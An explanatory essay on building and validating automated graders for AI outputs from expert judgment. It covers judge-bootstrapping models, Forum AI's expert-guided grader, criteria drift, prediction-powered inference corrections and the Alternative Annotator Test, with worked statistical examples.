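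Many of those rules came from records of how earlier cases had turned out, which evaluators of AI rarely have. But in 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that a rule built only from an expert's own verdicts can beat that expert. He used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by the personality-test scores of 861 patients. For each clinician he fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the test scores that matched the clinician's verdicts as closely as possible. The clinicians' verdicts correlated with the patients' diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the models' verdicts at 0.31.

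### Why a model can beat the judge it copies

A linear model always gives the same case the same score, whereas a person may not. If "accuracy" means correlation with the truth, the two are related by

judge's accuracy = R × model's accuracy + √(1 − R²) × accuracy of the departures

R is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the model's, and the departures are the parts of the judge's verdicts that the model fails to reproduce. If R is 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.50, and the departures are pure noise, the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40.

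A judge's departures from the model can also reflect knowledge. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the movies on a particular night. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A linear model misses decisive cues like this because they are rare and often not among its variables. In the example above, the judge matches the model's accuracy if the departures correlate with the truth at about 0.17. One departure worth keeping is a physician's decision to fail an otherwise excellent answer because it contains a lethal dose.

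The model also copies the judge's biases. If a physician overrates long answers, the model will give length a positive weight and overrate every long answer.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found a reason to doubt that these models capture much expertise. In 1979 he compared them with models that had random weights of the correct sign, and with models that weighted every variable equally. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

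| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, so the judges' weighting added little. Their useful knowledge was which variables to look at and whether higher or lower values were better, which experts can often state. An evaluator who builds an elaborate grader from expert judgment should therefore compare it with a simple one that weights the experts' criteria equally.

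### From interviews to an automated grader

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how Forum AI, a company that builds automated graders, does this with language models. It tested its method on AI answers about the news:

1. Senior experts discuss specific AI answers in interviews adapted from cognitive task analysis, the method that brought out the neonatal nurses' cues.
2. A small group at the company turns the interviews into written standards.
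3. Other experts apply the standards to AI answers. The company revises any standard on which they keep disagreeing, and a senior expert settles the remaining disputes to produce reference labels.
4. The company builds an automated grader and adjusts it until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

For source quality, the grader sorts each source an answer cites into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags outlets under state control. For neutrality, it follows a flowchart to a yes-or-no verdict, and if an answer fails, it records which way the answer leans.

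The study measures the grader with *F1*, which combines its hit rate with its precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

These are the results on items that the company had not used to adjust the grader:

| Standard | Agreement between two experts (alpha, 95% interval) | Grader's F1 against the reference labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
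| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| State control | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

The grader reproduces the labels well, although its F1 for type of source drops to 0.75 when all six types count equally. F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the 0.97 for state control doesn't show that the grader is more reliable than the experts, whose alpha was 0.69.

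There is less evidence about the experts. Only two experts labeled each set, with a third settling disputes. The intervals account for the choice of items but not of experts, and three of the four extend below the company's minimum of 0.67. The paper acknowledges that an equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

Forum AI also compared its source-quality grader with two that had no expert guidance. It had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each design a grader from a short description of the task and some sample answers without labels. The expert-guided grader's kappa with the experts on identifying bad sources was 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's grader and 0.03 for Claude Code's. The paper suggests that expert judgment contains tacit distinctions that are hard to infer from a task description and examples.

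A simpler explanation is that the two agents had not seen Forum AI's definition of a bad source, which was one that was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence. A capable person who hadn't seen that definition would probably do badly too. The expert-guided grader had both the written standards and repeated adjustment against labels, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Giving one agent only the standards and another only the labels would separate the two effects. If the standards alone closed most of the gap, little of the knowledge was tacit. That would differ from the case of the disguised articles, where a detection guide failed to help GPT-4o.

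Even the expert-guided grader was weak at comparing whole answers. Its average score for an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' average. The company also has a commercial interest in the method. It keeps its test sets private so that AI developers can't train for them, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### What revising the standards can cost

Revising a standard until experts agree can make the standard clearer, but it can also raise agreement by leaving experts less to judge, as narrow rubrics do. For example, the revised standard might have experts check whether a source is a scholarly article but not whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

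Suppose the quality of a citation is the sum of two equally important and unrelated things, the type of source and how well it supports the claim. Suppose also that experts agree perfectly about the type of source, but their ratings of how well it supports the claim correlate at only 0.5.

| What the experts score | Correlation between two experts | Correlation of one expert's score with true quality |
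| --- | --- | --- |
| Type and support | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Type only | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Dropping the disputed half of the standard makes the experts agree perfectly but makes their scores less valid. An automated grader built on the simpler standard could then match the experts on every item, and nobody could tell from its results what was missing. Averaging two experts' scores on the full standard would be better, because it raises the correlation with true quality to 0.89.

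Informed people can differ at a deep level without any of them being in error, which Forum AI calls "reasonable pluralism". It refers such cases to a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The grader then learns a single answer even though the experts had two. The company plans to label these cases as contested, which would let a grader learn to report them.

### Criteria drift

People also change their standards as they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine programmers use a tool that turns a person's grades and criteria into automated checks. Most of the programmers graded a language model's attempts to pick out the names of people, places and other things in 100 tweets.

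Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant wondered whether a name taken from a hashtag should count and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

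Grades made in a single pass can therefore follow one rule at the beginning and another at the end. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An automated grader trained on such grades would learn a mixture of rules. Experts can avoid this by grading a trial batch, settling the criteria, and then grading everything again from the start. Forum AI does something similar by fixing its standards before it adjusts the grader. This is demanding for experts, though. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team that was building a teaching chatbot and found that experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to design evaluation criteria (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*).

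Later work has questioned whether drift always improves the criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians and five math teachers wrote criteria for answers to three requests in their field. They then read three AI answers to each request and revised their criteria. Some changes clearly drew on their expertise. For example, one dietitian added a criterion to exclude diets she considered potentially harmful after an answer recommended them.

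Other changes to the criteria depended on what the AI happened to produce. None of the dietitians' first criteria concerned visual formatting, but after reading the answers they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about it. Criteria from experts, ordinary users and language models became more alike after all three were shown the same outputs. An expert who adjusts to one model's usual outputs may adopt standards that suit that model and penalize a different but equally good one.

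The study didn't test whether the later criteria were better. An evaluator could keep both versions, apply each to answers from a model that the experts hadn't seen, and check which one better predicts other experts' overall verdicts. Some tools now infer criteria from users' grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one that compares outputs the user scored alike with outputs the user scored differently. This may find criteria the user never stated, but it may also find accidental patterns, so its criteria need the same test on new outputs.

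Good criteria also don't guarantee that an automated grader will use them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while leaving the conversations and answers unchanged. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdicts, but the language models Gemma and LLaMA did so in only 16.8% and 32.2% of cases. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small language model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. But a grader that usually ignores a reversal is probably judging by its own impression of the answer. Evaluators can run this test on their own graders at little expense.

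### Adding experts' corrections to the grader's average

An automated grader can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as experts check a random sample of its verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average score, it gives

estimate = grader's average over all items + average of (expert's verdict − grader's verdict) over the sample

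Suppose an AI system has answered 10,000 questions and the automated grader passes 60% of the answers. Experts check a random sample of 200 answers. The grader had passed 120 of these (60%), while the experts pass 72 (36%), a difference of 24 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the pass rate for all 10,000 answers is 60% − 24% = 36%.

The experts' own pass rate on the sample is also 36%, so the grader doesn't change the estimate in this case. It does when the sample is unrepresentative. If the grader had passed 65% of the sample and the experts 41%, the sample would probably contain better answers than the full set. The experts' pass rate alone would then give an estimate of 41%, but the combined estimate would still be 36%.

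This makes the estimate more precise, though not by much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula for its variance, which in this example is

variance = (variance of the grader's verdicts) / 10,000 + (variance of the differences) / 200

Suppose the grader passes and the expert fails every answer on which they disagree. The difference is then −1 for 24% of answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 0.182. The variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

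standard error with the grader: √(0.24 / 10,000 + 0.182 / 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

standard error with experts alone: √(0.36 × 0.64 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert checks. Running the grader on a million answers instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 3.0 points.

The simple estimate can even be worse than ignoring the grader. If experts fail 28% of the answers after the grader passes them, but pass 4% after it fails them, the net difference is still 24 points. The differences vary more, however, and the standard error rises to 3.7 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the grader a weight, w, that depends on how well it tracks the experts:

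estimate = experts' average on the sample + w × (grader's average over all items − grader's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. When all the disagreements are in the same direction, the best weight is about 0.59, which lowers the standard error to 2.7 points. When they go in both directions, the best weight is about 0.42 and the standard error is 3.1 points.

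### When the gain is worth having

The value of a grader depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts', written ρ². Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses it to calculate how many expert verdicts the combination is worth. If experts check n of N items, and the grader has the best weight, then

equivalent expert verdicts = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

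In the example with one-way disagreements, ρ² is 0.375, so the 200 checks are worth about 316. Other graders would give these results if the experts still passed 36% of answers:

| ρ² | 200 checks are worth | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 0.2 | 249 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 329 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 485 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 926 | 1.6 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader below 0.2. If a grader passes 60% of answers and experts pass 36%, its ρ² can't exceed 0.375 even if it passes every answer the experts pass, so it would have to become stricter to score higher.

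Human preferences are often too hard to predict for the method to help much. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If each side wins half the time and there are no ties, ρ² is about 0.13, so adding the grader would help at most as much as collecting 16% more human verdicts. By the same rough calculation, GDPval's automated grader, with 66% agreement, would help slightly less.

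Disagreement among experts also limits the gain. Two HealthBench physicians who graded the same case had a kappa of about 0.36. Even a grader that perfectly captured what physicians have in common could therefore reach a ρ² of only about 0.36 with a single physician's verdicts, because it can't predict that physician's personal reactions. A low correlation may mean the experts are unreliable, not that the grader is bad. Measuring how well experts agree on a shared subset of items would help distinguish the two.

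The newest models are especially hard to grade this way. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half. In experiments, they found larger reductions only when the best models graded much weaker ones. The proof applies to pass-or-fail grading against a correct verdict.

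They also show how an uncorrected grader can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a grader uses its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the key, and 80 of them are right. Models A and B both answer those 80 correctly, and of the other 20, A gets five right and B gets 15. On those 20, the grader marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives A 95 points and B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

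High agreement with experts is therefore no reason to skip the correction. Arawjo simulated studies that used raw automated scores to compare two equally good groups. On rating scales, the studies were most likely to report a false difference when the grader's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a small bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the grader has little random error. If such a grader adds a fraction of a point for length, a wordy system will reliably appear to beat an equally good concise one. With pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement, measured by kappa, reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time in one set of simulations.

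The correction itself works only under certain conditions:

- Experts must check a random sample. If they look only at doubtful cases, the average difference will not apply to the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier verdicts, although newer ones can adjust for it.
- The sample must not include items that developers used to adjust the grader. The grader will do unusually well on those, and the correction will be too small.
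- Each system under test needs its own sample, because a grader may be lenient with one system and strict with another.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert verdicts for each system, and his software refuses to apply the correction with fewer than 15.

The correction estimates what the experts would have said about all 10,000 answers, so any bias they share remains in the result. Known-answer items can help reduce that bias. If the experts pass 90% of the good answers among these items and 10% of the bad ones, the correction for an imperfect test lowers the estimate from 36% to about 33%. The best standard error then grows from 2.7 points to about 3.4, even before allowing for uncertainty in the experts' error rates. An evaluator with several experts could also weight each expert's verdicts by that expert's record on known-answer items, as Cooke's method does with numerical estimates.

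### When a grader may replace a person

Correcting an average doesn't fix any particular verdict, so a developer who needs to know whether one answer is safe still has to decide whether to trust the grader on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this. The test leaves out each human judge in turn and checks whether the grader agrees with the remaining judges about as well as the omitted judge did. The grader passes if it does so for at least half of the judges, with a small allowance in each comparison because it costs less than a human.

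Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, published a version in November that also works when different people graded different items. It needs at least three human verdicts on each item and repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a random set of items, allowing repeats, and three human verdicts for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among the human verdicts, using Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three verdicts on each item with the grader's, and calculate alpha again.

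The grader passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

alpha with the grader + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) > human alpha

If the human alpha is 0.70, for example, the allowance is 0.03, so alpha with the grader has to stay above 0.67.

Omar and colleagues tried the test on 18 language models and 20 sets of human verdicts. With the default instructions, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations. When each grader used the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. The task made a large difference. Every grader passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion.

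One set of images had independently known labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when the human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a grader that answered at random could pass when people barely agreed with each other.

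The test compares the grader with people's verdicts, so a grader that shares their mistakes may pass because of them. Passing also shows only that the grader can replace one member of a three-person panel. If three people each misjudge 10% of items, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on about 2.8%. A grader with the same 10% error rate could fairly replace any one of them, but using it alone would more than triple the panel's errors. Running it three times would help little if it kept making the same mistakes.

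Forum AI couldn't have used this test on its grader, because only two experts had labeled every item. A third set of labels for the roughly 150 sources in its test set would probably be enough. The company could then use the same labels to correct the grader's averages, if those sources were a random sample of the ones it wanted to grade.
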